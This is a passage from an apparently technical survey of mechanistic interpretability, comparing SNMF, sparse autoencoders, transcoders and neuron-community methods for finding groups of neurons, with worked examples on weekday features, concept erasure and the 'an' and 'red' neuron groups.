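The erasure experiment by Suslik and colleagues comes closest to holding the concepts fixed. SNMF and the SAE-based CRISP had the same concepts and sentences, and the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. The researchers asked about the erased concepts and about similar subjects that the model should still know, such as other fantasy novels after erasing Harry Potter. These are the percentages of correct answers:

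| Model and method | Erased concept, multiple choice | Erased concept, open-ended | Similar subjects, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SNMF | 43.7 | 12.9 | 48.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 32.9 | 2.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SNMF | 43.8 | 10.7 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP | 36.9 | 4.8 | 43.4 |

CRISP removed more of the target knowledge in both models. SNMF did less damage to open-ended answers on similar subjects, but CRISP was about one point better on multiple-choice questions about those subjects. SNMF's lead in steering therefore doesn't extend to this task, where both methods have the same concepts. The experiment can't show whether the features or the editing procedure made the difference, because CRISP finetunes the model to suppress its features, whereas the SNMF version removes directions from the MLP weights without finetuning.

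## Neurons shared between related features

A steering test examines one feature at a time, but an MLP layer may build many features from overlapping groups of neurons. These overlaps are easy to find in the feature matrix $Z$ because each column assigns weights to the same list of neurons. Shafran and colleagues used $Z$ to study how features with related meanings, such as the days of the week, share neurons.

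### Counting shared neurons

The first step is to binarise $Z$. In each column, the largest weights become 1 and all the others become 0. If $\bar Z$ is the result, the product

$$M = \bar Z^\top \bar Z$$

has one row and one column per feature. The entry $M_{ij}$ is the number of neurons that features $i$ and $j$ have in common, and the diagonal entry $M_{ii}$ is the number of neurons in feature $i$. (Shafran and colleagues write the product in the opposite order, but with features as columns that would compare neurons instead.)

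For example, suppose that four features use these neurons:

| Feature | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Tuesday | 1, 2, 3, 6 |
| Saturday | 1, 2, 4, 7 |
| Sunday | 1, 2, 4, 8 |

The counts are then

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 & 2 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 4 & 3 \\ 2 & 2 & 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four days share neurons 1 and 2. Monday and Tuesday also share neuron 3, Saturday and Sunday share neuron 4, and each day has one neuron of its own.

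The number of neurons in each feature and the number each pair shares don't prove that related features have a common core plus neurons of their own. For example, three features with neurons {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} each have two neurons and share one with each of the others, but no neuron belongs to all three and none belongs to only one. To find a common core, a researcher has to compare which neurons are in each group.

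Some overlap occurs by chance. In GPT-2 Small, two random groups of 154 neurons out of 3,072 would share about eight. The counts also leave out the signs of the weights, so two features count as overlapping even if they use the same neurons to push the output in opposite directions.

### A core for the days of the week

Shafran and colleagues compared seven features, one for each day of the week, with randomly chosen features from the same factorisation. The day features had many neurons in common but shared few with the random features. The Monday to Friday features shared more neurons with one another than with the weekend features, and the Saturday and Sunday features had additional neurons in common.

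To test what these neurons do, the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified either the core (the neurons that all seven features share) or the neurons exclusive to one day. They then measured how the logits of the seven day names changed. Each row below is a day name, and each column is the group of neurons amplified.

| Day name | Core | Mon only | Tue only | Wed only | Thu only | Fri only | Sat only | Sun only |
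|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.8 | 2.0 | −3.3 | −2.7 | −0.9 | −2.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Tuesday | 5.7 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −1.0 | −2.8 | −0.7 | −1.7 |
| Wednesday | 5.4 | −1.0 | −2.2 | 2.5 | 0.6 | −2.7 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| Thursday | 5.8 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −2.7 | 4.5 | −1.6 | −0.7 | −2.0 |
| Friday | 6.0 | −0.8 | −2.4 | −4.3 | −0.1 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Saturday | 5.4 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −1.9 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
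| Sunday | 4.7 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −0.5 | −2.6 | 0.7 | 2.6 |

The core raised every day by 4.7 to 6.0. Each day's exclusive neurons raised that day by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered all the others, except that Thursday's raised Wednesday and Saturday's raised Sunday.

Tuesday's neurons work mainly by suppressing other days. They raise Tuesday by only 0.5 but lower Monday by 3.3, which multiplies the ratio of Tuesday's probability to Monday's by about 45 ($e^{3.8} \approx 45$). If the effects of the core and exclusive neurons added up, Tuesday would rise by 6.2 and no other day by more than 3.6. The researchers did not test this, because they amplified the groups separately.

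The table supports the idea of a shared core plus more specific neurons, but it covers only the names of days. Raising every token's logit by 5 would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so the core's effect is meaningful only if other words rose less. Results for unrelated words, and for random groups of neurons of the same size, would show whether the effect is meaningful. The researchers also did not test the neurons shared only by Monday to Friday, or those shared only by Saturday and Sunday.

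### Factorising the features again

Comparing features in pairs becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Shafran and colleagues therefore applied SNMF to its own output. After factorising the activations as $A \approx Z_0Y_0$, they factorised the feature matrix as $Z_0 \approx Z_1Y_1$ with fewer features, and then continued in the same way:

$$A \approx Z_L Y_L \cdots Y_1 Y_0$$

They used 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 features. Gradient descent then adjusted all the matrices together to reduce the error in reconstructing $A$.

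Each column of $Y_1$ describes one of the original features as a combination of the new, broader ones. If a broad feature contributes strongly to a specific one, the two are treated as parent and child. Multiplying the coefficient matrices to get $Y_1Y_0$ links the parent to tokens in the text, so it can be named from its top examples.

In the example with eight neurons, merging Monday and Tuesday by averaging them gives a weight of 1 on neurons 1, 2 and 3 and ½ on neurons 5 and 6. If a limit on group size then removes the smaller weights, only the neurons that both days share remain.

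The experiment on GPT-2 Small used sentences about days, months and other units of time. Features for individual days merged into features for midweek and the weekend, and then into one for all days of the week. The weekend feature responded to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend".

The evidence for a hierarchy in the model is that the merged features make sense together. A tree like this is not enough by itself, because going from 400 features to 50 forces features to merge, so the method would produce some kind of tree from any set of features. Trees from a more general dataset included features for dining and music, but the researchers chose these examples by hand. In another of their examples, the features had similar grammar but different meanings.

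### Do parents promote the same words as their children?

A larger test, which did not depend on chosen examples, used 50 nouns, such as "car", and their parts and members from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. A language model wrote five sentences about each relationship, for a total of 873. The researchers then factorised the activations into 500 features and those features into 200 parents. They counted a feature as a child if it accounted for at least 2.5% of a parent's total coefficients.

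For each parent with two or more children, they amplified the parent and each child separately on 20 prompts. Coverage is the share of the children's top ten promoted tokens that also appeared among the parent's top 50.

| Model | Parents tested | Coverage | Coverage with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 67 | 0.37 | 0.00 |

Parents promoted many of the same words as their children, while unrelated features promoted almost none of them. Children of the same parent rarely promoted the same words as each other. Shafran and colleagues call this strong evidence that the hierarchies are systematic properties of the MLP activation space.

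The random baseline is too weak to support that conclusion. The algorithm fits the parents to reconstruct the original features, which makes each parent roughly a weighted sum of its children. Such a sum tends to promote its children's words even if the children have nothing in common. If one feature raises "tire" by 4 and another raises "opera" by 4, their average raises both words by 2. That average could have perfect coverage even if the two features share no neurons. A better baseline would combine randomly chosen features into artificial parents and measure how well those parents cover their children.

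The researchers also averaged the coverage of individual children to check that the overall coverage did not all come from one child. The averages were 0.47 and 0.38, almost the same as the overall figures. But the two measures have to be similar when the children promote different words, even if all the coverage comes from one child. If a parent covers nine of one child's ten words and none of the other's ten, both measures are 0.45. The weekday experiment involves only seven features, but it is better evidence of shared structure because it tests the shared neurons directly.

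### Feature splitting and absorption

SAE researchers have seen the same relationship in reverse. In feature splitting, one feature in a small SAE corresponds to several in a larger one, as Bricken and colleagues found with base64 features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe an example in *A is for Absorption*, where an SAE for Gemma-2-2B has one feature for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with an uppercase L. They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem, because both features are easy to identify.

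Feature absorption is more misleading. Another SAE had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A more specific feature for "short" activated instead, and its direction contained part of the "starts with S" direction. Removing this specific feature strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". Removing everything in it except the "starts with S" component had no significant effect.

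The sparsity penalty encourages merging two features that occur together into one. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and "short", so that $p + c$ represents the word "short". If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the feature strengths, two separate features, each at strength 1, have a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature in the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt2$ at strength $\sqrt2$ gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$.

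Chanin and colleagues confirmed absorption using artificial data with known features. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

### Is splitting a product of training?

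Shafran and colleagues argue that feature splitting reflects how the model composes neurons and is not necessarily a by-product of SAE training. Their results support part of this claim. SNMF does not penalise the number of features per token, so such a penalty can't explain why the day features share neurons. If the same neurons are active for all seven days of the week, that pattern is already in the recorded activations before any factorisation.

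However, the activations don't determine how to divide those neurons into features. Each SNMF day feature contains the core and the day's own neurons, just as the absorbed "short" feature contains "starts with S". Eight features, one for the core and one for each day's exclusive neurons, could describe the same activations equally well. SNMF needs only seven features if each one includes the core, so a small $k$ favours the combined version. The sharing of neurons can therefore be a fact about the model even if the number and contents of the features depend on the method.

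One way to decide between the two descriptions would be to look for text that activates only the core, such as "one day next week". If the core often fires without any day's exclusive neurons, that is a good reason to treat it as a separate feature.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that models represent many concepts along curves or surfaces, which an SAE has to describe with straight directions. Three directions are enough to describe a circle in a plane if their strengths can't be negative, but most points then need two directions at once. If the SAE instead has one direction for each day of the week, each day needs only one, which a sparsity penalty favours. They trained five types of SAE on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and found features selective for individual days. On this account, the curve is in the model, but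 the number of features it is split into depends on the SAE.

### Shared neurons without a shared category

Features can also share neurons without belonging to the same category. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks on logical formulas and read the features from the signs of the weights. Each feature used several neurons that all performed the same calculation, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ to detect that two inputs are both 1. Different features used overlapping sets of neurons, which caused interference. Ordinary training can therefore produce shared neurons without an SAE, but in these networks the sharing saves space and does not represent a broader concept.

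In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a different reason for neuron sharing in Llama-3.1-8B. The model uses many of the same neurons to answer "What is six months after August?" as it does for ordinary addition. It first computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the residual stream from such questions into unrelated addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

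To find the neurons, they first looked for a small subspace of the residual stream that carries the answer after layer 18. They then measured how much of each neuron's output direction $v_i$ lies in it:

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^\top v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. For addition, the subspace has 16 dimensions out of 4,096, so a random direction would score about 0.06. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons passed it. They ran the same search for the other tasks and found only neurons among these 28, except for one hours neuron that they ignored. The accuracies below are for offsets of up to one week, one year or one day, and for sums of numbers up to 100.

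| Task | Neurons above the threshold | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons removed | Other layer-18 neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 15 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Months | 16 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Hours | 26 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Addition | 28 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The 28 neurons are about 0.2% of the layer, yet they account for most of its contribution to all four tasks. They form groups whose activations repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. For a sum of 14, the neurons with period 2 indicate an even number, and those with period 10 indicate a number ending in 4. The weekday results are harder to explain in detail. One experiment worked best when the researchers counted Monday as 5, and another when they counted Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

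Days, months and hours share these neurons because the model performs the same operation on them. The number of overlapping neurons would be much the same whether they represented "unit of time" or "add these numbers". The signs of the 28 activations also matter, since reversing them lowered accuracy on addition to 3.0%, far below the accuracy after removing the neurons.

### The circle of days

Shafran and colleagues chose units of time partly because of earlier work on the geometry of weekdays. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues grouped SAE features with similar directions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days in calendar order around a circle. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into independent parts or parts that never occur together, and the circle scored well on their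 approximate tests for irreducibility. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the day's position on the circle while the model answered questions such as "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, this had almost the same effect as replacing the layer's whole activation vector.

Adding groups of neurons can produce a circle. If $c$ is the direction that all days share, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are perpendicular directions, then the direction for day $k$ can be

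$$f_k = c + r(\cos\theta_k\,e_1 + \sin\theta_k\,e_2), \qquad \theta_k = \frac{2\pi k}{7}$$

The first term resembles the core, and the second resembles the exclusive neurons. Engels and colleagues also found a shared direction for intensity and described the overall shape as a cone. An equal mixture of two neighbouring days gives a point halfway between them, slightly inside the circle.

The logits in the GPT-2 Large experiment look only slightly circular. If each day's exclusive neurons wrote to a circle of evenly spaced days, and the model read the days from the same circle, the effects on days zero, one, two and three steps away would be in the proportions 1, 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, so the logits of neighbouring days would rise. The averages in the table are 2.3, −1.2, −1.8 and −1.8, so neighbouring days fall, though less than more distant ones. This comparison is somewhat biased against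 finding a circle, because the exclusive groups leave out any neurons that neighbouring days share. Amplifying the complete day features would be a better test.

Later work suggests that positions between the days may carry little meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early" and "very late" moved a day towards the previous or next one. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. However, clock times moved the day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours.

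Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than a continuous ring. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", uncertainty moved the representation from one day's position straight towards the centre, rather than around the circle towards the other day. Additive groups can describe this easily if the core is a separate feature, because the core stays at full strength while the day's own feature weakens. If the core is instead built into every day's feature, weakening the Monday feature also weakens the core, and the other days' features have to become active to restore it.

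The model also doesn't seem to add days by moving around the circle. Feucht and colleagues found no reliable circle for the answer at the final token until layers 22 to 25, after layer 18 had combined the day with the number. Accuracy was 95.2% when the answer fell within the same Monday-to-Sunday week and 64.9% when it went past Sunday, whereas rotation would make the two cases equally easy.

A list of day features leaves out their order, such as Tuesday coming between Monday and Wednesday. Overlap counts recover the division between weekdays and weekend, but Shafran and colleagues did not report whether the counts recover the full sequence. Bhalla and colleagues compared ways of finding which SAE features belong to the same curve, using three features each for days, colours and temperatures. Patterns of which features activated together or excluded one another clearly separated the three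 concepts, but similarity between the features' directions did not.

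## Grouping neurons by joint effect or by clustering

SNMF finds neurons in one layer that fire on the same tokens, but these neurons can push the model towards different predictions. In 2026, some researchers instead grouped neurons across many layers by their effect on the output. Others looked for small groups of neurons behind transcoder features and within the activations of a single neuron.

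### Firing together and mattering together

The simplest attribution score is a neuron's activation $h$ times a slope. If $p$ is the probability of the model's most likely next token, the size of the score is

$$\left|\, h \cdot \frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} \,\right|$$

Suppose neuron A has an activation of 4 and a slope of 0.05, while neuron B has an activation of 0.5 and a slope of 2. Their scores are 0.2 and 1, so B matters five times as much as A. SNMF's squared error instead gives more weight to neurons with large activations, such as A.

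The slope also changes from token to token. A neuron for plural subjects could stay active throughout "The keys to the old cabinet", but it would have a large effect on the next token only where a verb should come next. SNMF would treat the neuron as equally present on all these words.

However, a score based on the next token misses some useful neurons. For example, a neuron may record the topic of a text, which attention then carries to a later position where the model uses it. This neuron could have almost no effect on the next token. SNMF can still put it in a group, because the method uses only activations.

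### Neuron communities

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) searched for neurons that matter together. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on 10 million prompts from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. They scored every neuron at the last token of each prompt with the formula above and kept the top five in each layer. They excluded the last two layers, where the important effects seemed to involve more neurons, which left 150 neurons per prompt.

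As a check, they ranked the neurons in layer 18 on arithmetic prompts. Depending on the task, the top 40 included 61% to 93% of the arithmetic neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found by another method.

The researchers next link neurons that often appear in the top five on the same prompts. They use a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a pair's count is above the level expected by chance. A plain count would favour neurons that appear often, since these also appear together often by chance.

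The researchers linked two neurons only if they appeared together on at least five prompts and the number of shared prompts had a z-score of at least 8. If two unrelated neurons each appear on 1% of the 10 million prompts, they should appear together on about 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 32, so 1,300 shared prompts would give a z-score above 9. If each appears on 10% of prompts, they should appear together on about 100,000, with a standard deviation of about 300, so 101,000 shared prompts would give a z-score of only about 3.

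The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in networks, then divides the neurons into groups. It scores each group by adding up the z-scores of the links inside it and subtracting a fixed penalty, $\gamma$, for every pair of members. Suppose three neurons already form a group, and a fourth has a link with a z-score of 100 to each of them. Adding the fourth neuron increases the sum of z-scores by 300 and the total penalty by $3\gamma$. The algorithm therefore adds the neuron if $\gamma = 64$, when the penalty increases by 192, but not if $\gamma = 256$, when it increases by 768.

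The researchers used six values of $\gamma$ between 32 and 1,024 and pooled the results, keeping groups of up to 128 neurons. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

They then tested the groups, which they call communities, on another 10 million prompts. A community usually spans several layers, and a test may cover all of these layers or only some of them. For a community to explain a prompt within a set of layers, it has to meet three conditions:

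- Setting the community's neurons to zero changes the next-token distribution by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the always-on ones, also changes it by at least 0.7.
- Keeping only the community and the always-on neurons in those layers changes it by at most 0.2.

All the changes are at the last token. The condition about removing whole layers rules out trivial successes. If the model can make a prediction without certain layers, then keeping any few of their neurons will preserve that prediction.

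### Six neurons for the word "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model predicts "essential" with 75% probability. If the researchers remove six neurons from this community, the most likely word becomes "crucial", which doesn't fit after "an".

The six neurons are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. To find out how widely the model relies on them, Shilov and colleagues collected 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on those prompts.

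| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Mean change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The six community neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| All except the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The top token's probability averaged 0.57 before any change. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons, and ten of them are enough to keep most predictions nearly intact. Removing six random neurons had almost no effect.

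Removing the six neurons did more damage, measured by median KL divergence, than removing nearly everything in their layers. This may be because the remaining neurons still promote words such as "crucial" with nothing to oppose them. The removal hardly changed the model's predictions on a few prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", where the model probably has other ways to find the next word.

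The community is also specific to its task. The full version passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an".

Next, the researchers took 100 prompts on which the community had passed and tried all 64 combinations of its six neurons. In each case, they kept the always-on neurons and set all the others in the six layers to zero.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
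|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

In the community of six neurons, the one in layer 14 produces most of the effect by itself, yet removing it while the other five remain makes almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". Someone who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, even though removing all six ruins most predictions.

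A gradient-based method could also miss redundant neurons, because the others in the group may compensate for a small change in one of them. Ranking neurons within each layer probably helps, since a neuron can then reach its layer's top five even with a low score.

Not every community has this kind of backup. One community of seven neurons copies names from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe". Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

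SNMF, as Shafran and colleagues use it, could not have found the "an" community. They factorise each layer separately, so the six neurons would end up in six different features. Someone would then have to notice that these features belong together.

### How much the communities explain

For 10.3% of test prompts, at least one community met all three conditions in at least one layer. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Small communities account for much of this, as those with at most 16 neurons explained 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

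These figures are for partial explanations, since a community that passes in one layer accounts only for that layer's contribution at the last token. The other layers, the attention blocks and all earlier positions still work normally. The researchers also tried thousands of communities and many sets of layers, so each prompt had many chances to pass.

To measure how often groups explain prompts by chance, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers and each neuron's overall frequency. In a smaller experiment with 1 million prompts, the shuffled groups explained about 3% of prompts in at least one layer, compared with 9.94% for the real communities. Chance grouping therefore accounts for roughly a third of the headline figure.

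The smaller experiment also compared ways of choosing the top five neurons in each layer. It provides the most direct evidence that neurons activating together is not the same as neurons jointly affecting the model's output.

| Score for choosing neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × slope | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × slope | 9.04% |
| Slope alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × length of output vector | 2.74% |
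| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

When the researchers grouped neurons by how strongly they fired, the groups did no better than shuffled ones. Adjusting for the length of each neuron's output vector didn't help, and neither did standardising the activations, which stops neurons with large typical values from dominating.

The result means that strong activation is a poor guide to which neurons produce a particular prediction. It does not show that SNMF groups are no better than chance. The tests measure effects on the next token, which the slope estimates, so they favour scores that include the slope. Choosing the five most active neurons per layer is also much cruder than SNMF, which uses all the neurons' activations and searches for stable proportions between them.

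### What the communities do

Shilov and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra sort 5,281 communities into eight classes, based on the prompts each community explained and the studied model's predictions with and without it. The table shows some of these classes.

| Class | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases, such as "each other" | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
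| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Few communities deal with grammar, but each of those applies to many sentences. Most of the others deal with a particular word or phrase. For example, one pair of neurons in layer 29 mainly makes the word "fractions" less likely. SNMF features such as "historical documentation" describe what a passage is about, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of structure. Part of the difference comes from the data, since Shafran and colleagues built their dataset around 20 concepts. The class labels are only a rough guide, and the researchers warn that some may be wrong or too broad.

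The method can't find a group whose neurons act at different token positions. For example, to complete "2+5=", some neurons might process the numbers where they occur and others might add them at the equals sign, but the method examines only the neurons at the equals sign.

At each value of $\gamma$, a neuron can belong to only one community. This conflicts with the weekday experiment, in which seven features shared a core of neurons. A single division would have to assign that core to one day or make it a separate community. Pooling six divisions lets communities overlap, but only if they come from different values of $\gamma$.

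The score also ignores the sign of a neuron's effect. A neuron that promotes the predicted word and one that suppresses it can both reach the top five, so a community may contain neurons with opposite effects. The communities also depended on the choice of text. The other 90% of prompts may involve small groups that the search missed, or too many neurons for any small group to explain them.

### The colour red

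A transcoder feature that matches no single neuron might still be a combination of a few. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined this possibility with the prompt "Translation of the word 'Красное':", where the Russian word means "red". Gemma 3 4B correctly predicts "red", but it has no dedicated neuron for the colour in layer 22. Three polysemantic neurons are active on the Russian word instead:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red", but also to "transparent", "display" and "visibility".
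- Neuron 7405 responds to many colours and to the word "color".
- Neuron 10102 responds to "red", "ted" and "teddy", which sound alike.

One of the researchers' own transcoders had several features whose strongest activations were all on "red". One was a near copy of neuron 10102. Two others did not closely match any neuron, so Shabalin and Piotrowski tried to rebuild their output directions from those of the neurons. They used orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the neuron that best fits whatever is still unexplained. After four neurons, the results were

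$$f_{28197} \approx 0.68\,n_{5039} + 0.38\,n_{7405} + 0.15\,n_{10100} + 0.09\,n_{4137}$$

$$f_{29081} \approx 0.49\,n_{5039} + 0.40\,n_{7405} + 0.21\,n_{10102} + 0.18\,n_{10100}$$

where $n_i$ is the output direction of neuron $i$. The four-neuron sums had cosine similarities of 0.85 and 0.78 to the features, compared with 0.73 and 0.58 for neuron 5039 alone. Both sums make intuitive sense. A neuron for red and transparent things, together with one for colours, leaves little except the colour red.

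Squaring the cosine similarities gives the share of each feature's squared length that the neurons explain. Adding the extra neurons raises this share from 53% to 72% for the first feature and from 34% to 61% for the second. If the part left to explain were a random direction, the best-matching neuron in this layer would typically explain less than 1% of it, so the extra neurons are not chance matches. But 28% of the first feature's squared length and 39% of the second's are still unexplained.

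A direction in the output can come from many different groups of neurons, so a good fit alone doesn't show that these neurons produced it. All five neurons in the two formulas were active on the Russian word, with activations from 0.86 to 8.00. Ablation experiments also suggested that the combined output of neurons 5039 and 7405 helps the model predict "red".

SNMF is designed to find cases like this one, where several neurons in one layer fire together and have a clearer meaning as a group than separately. But this example comes from a single prompt and a single layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents these features. In Google's transcoder for the same layer, the features that appeared in the circuit all closely matched individual neurons, and one mixed "red" and "transparent" just as much as its neuron did.

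### Training transcoders towards small groups

If most transcoder features are combinations of a few neurons, training should make this structure clearer. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried two methods on the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. One of them, the neuron feature transcoder, gives each neuron 16 features, which can be active only when the neuron is among the layer's most active. These features can divide a neuron's activations into different meanings, such as "red" and "transparent".

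The other method adds a term called the sparse neuron reconstruction loss to the usual objective. For each feature, it picks the four neurons that are most similar to it and adds up their directions, weighting each by its similarity. Training then increases the cosine similarity between the feature and this sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\lambda \sum_j \left(c^{\text{enc}}_j + c^{\text{dec}}_j\right), \qquad c_j = \cos\Big(w_j,\ \sum_{i \in S_j} s_{ji}\,n_i\Big)$$

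Here $w_j$ is the feature's direction, $S_j$ is its set of four neurons, and $s_{ji}$ is the similarity between the feature and neuron $i$. The loss applies to both the input directions ($c^{\text{enc}}$) and the output directions ($c^{\text{dec}}$).

For example, suppose the four neurons have perpendicular unit directions and similarities of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 to the feature. Their sum then has a similarity of 0.81 to the feature, so training can gain up to 0.19 by moving the feature closer to the sum. But a feature that copies one neuron exactly also gets a similarity of 1, so the loss rewards copies of single neurons as much as combinations of several.

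The table compares these transcoders with an ordinary one and with one whose features were only initialized near neuron directions. The two columns on active neurons show how often, when a feature was active, its closest neuron, or at least one of the next three closest, was among the layer's 128 most active.

| Transcoder | Unexplained variance | KL divergence | Closest neuron active | One of the next three active |
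|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.195 | 1.29 | 64% | 77% |
| Started near neurons | 0.209 | 1.16 | 66% | 70% |
| Neuron feature transcoder | 0.221 | 1.15 | 100% | 66% |
| Sparse neuron reconstruction loss | 0.213 | 1.38 | 71% | 57% |

Both methods tie features to neurons, but they reconstruct the layer only slightly worse than the ordinary transcoder. The ordinary transcoder's features already tend to be active along with several related neurons, far more often than the roughly 1% expected by chance for a single neuron. This supports the idea that features reflect small groups of neurons.

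The new loss did not strengthen the pattern. The closest neuron was active more often, but the next three were active less often, which suggests that features moved towards single neurons rather than combinations of neurons. The design of the neuron feature transcoder guarantees its 100%, so that figure is not evidence for or against the pattern.

### Clusters within one neuron's activations

Another test of the idea did not rely on transcoder features. When a polysemantic neuron fires for different reasons, different neurons should be active alongside it. For example, when neuron 5039 fires, the colour neuron should be active for "red" but not for "transparent".

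The study took 50 random neurons from the layer and divided each neuron's activations into clusters. One method used plain k-means to group the layer's activation vectors into 16 clusters by cosine similarity, leaving out the neuron under study and the eight most widely active neurons. In the other methods, each transcoder feature defined one cluster.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in two tests. In one, it read ten texts from each of two clusters and decided which cluster another text belonged to. K-means and the researchers' own transcoders all scored between 92% and 94%, so the clusters were easy to tell apart.

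In the harder test, the judge had to match a cluster to the four neurons closest to it, using texts that activated those neurons. This shows whether a few other neurons are enough to identify the cluster.

| Clustering method | Accuracy in matching clusters to neurons |
|---|---|
| K-means | 0.764 |
| Ordinary transcoder | 0.731 |
| Google's transcoder (sparser version) | 0.694 |
| Sparse neuron reconstruction loss | 0.657 |
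| Transcoder started near neurons | 0.629 |
| Neuron feature transcoder | 0.598 |

K-means did best, although nothing in it favours small groups of neurons. It beat the two methods designed to tie features to neurons by more than the margin of error, and the ordinary transcoder by less. Shabalin and Piotrowski call the result surprising and say it needs further scrutiny.

These results give mixed support to the hypothesis that common features are sparse combinations of neurons. As the hypothesis predicts, the activations contain clusters identifiable from a handful of neurons. But training transcoders towards such combinations did not recover the clusters better than ordinary training, and the researchers found no clear connection between the k-means clusters and transcoder features. They also have no method for understanding combinations of dozens or hundreds of neurons.

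It is also easier to identify a cluster from four neurons than to reproduce it with them. A k-means centre gives a weight to every neuron in the layer, and the four largest may account for only a small part of the total weight. K-means may also have had an advantage in the test. Its centres are averages of activations, so the neurons with the largest weights are necessarily active on the cluster's texts, whereas a neuron whose weights resemble those of a transcoder feature might not be active on that feature's texts.

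The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for SNMF. K-means is a restricted form of the same factorisation, so if it can find recognisable groups of neurons in raw activations, SNMF should be able to as well. SNMF would also allow a token to belong to several groups, which suits the two "red" features because both are active on the same word.

### Grouping neurons in a circuit

In their work on state capitals, Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by hand. A follow-up by Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automates the grouping and the labels. ADAG finds the circuit with RelP, the attribution method from the earlier work, and then gives each neuron two lists of numbers for each prompt:

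$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = h \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial h}$$

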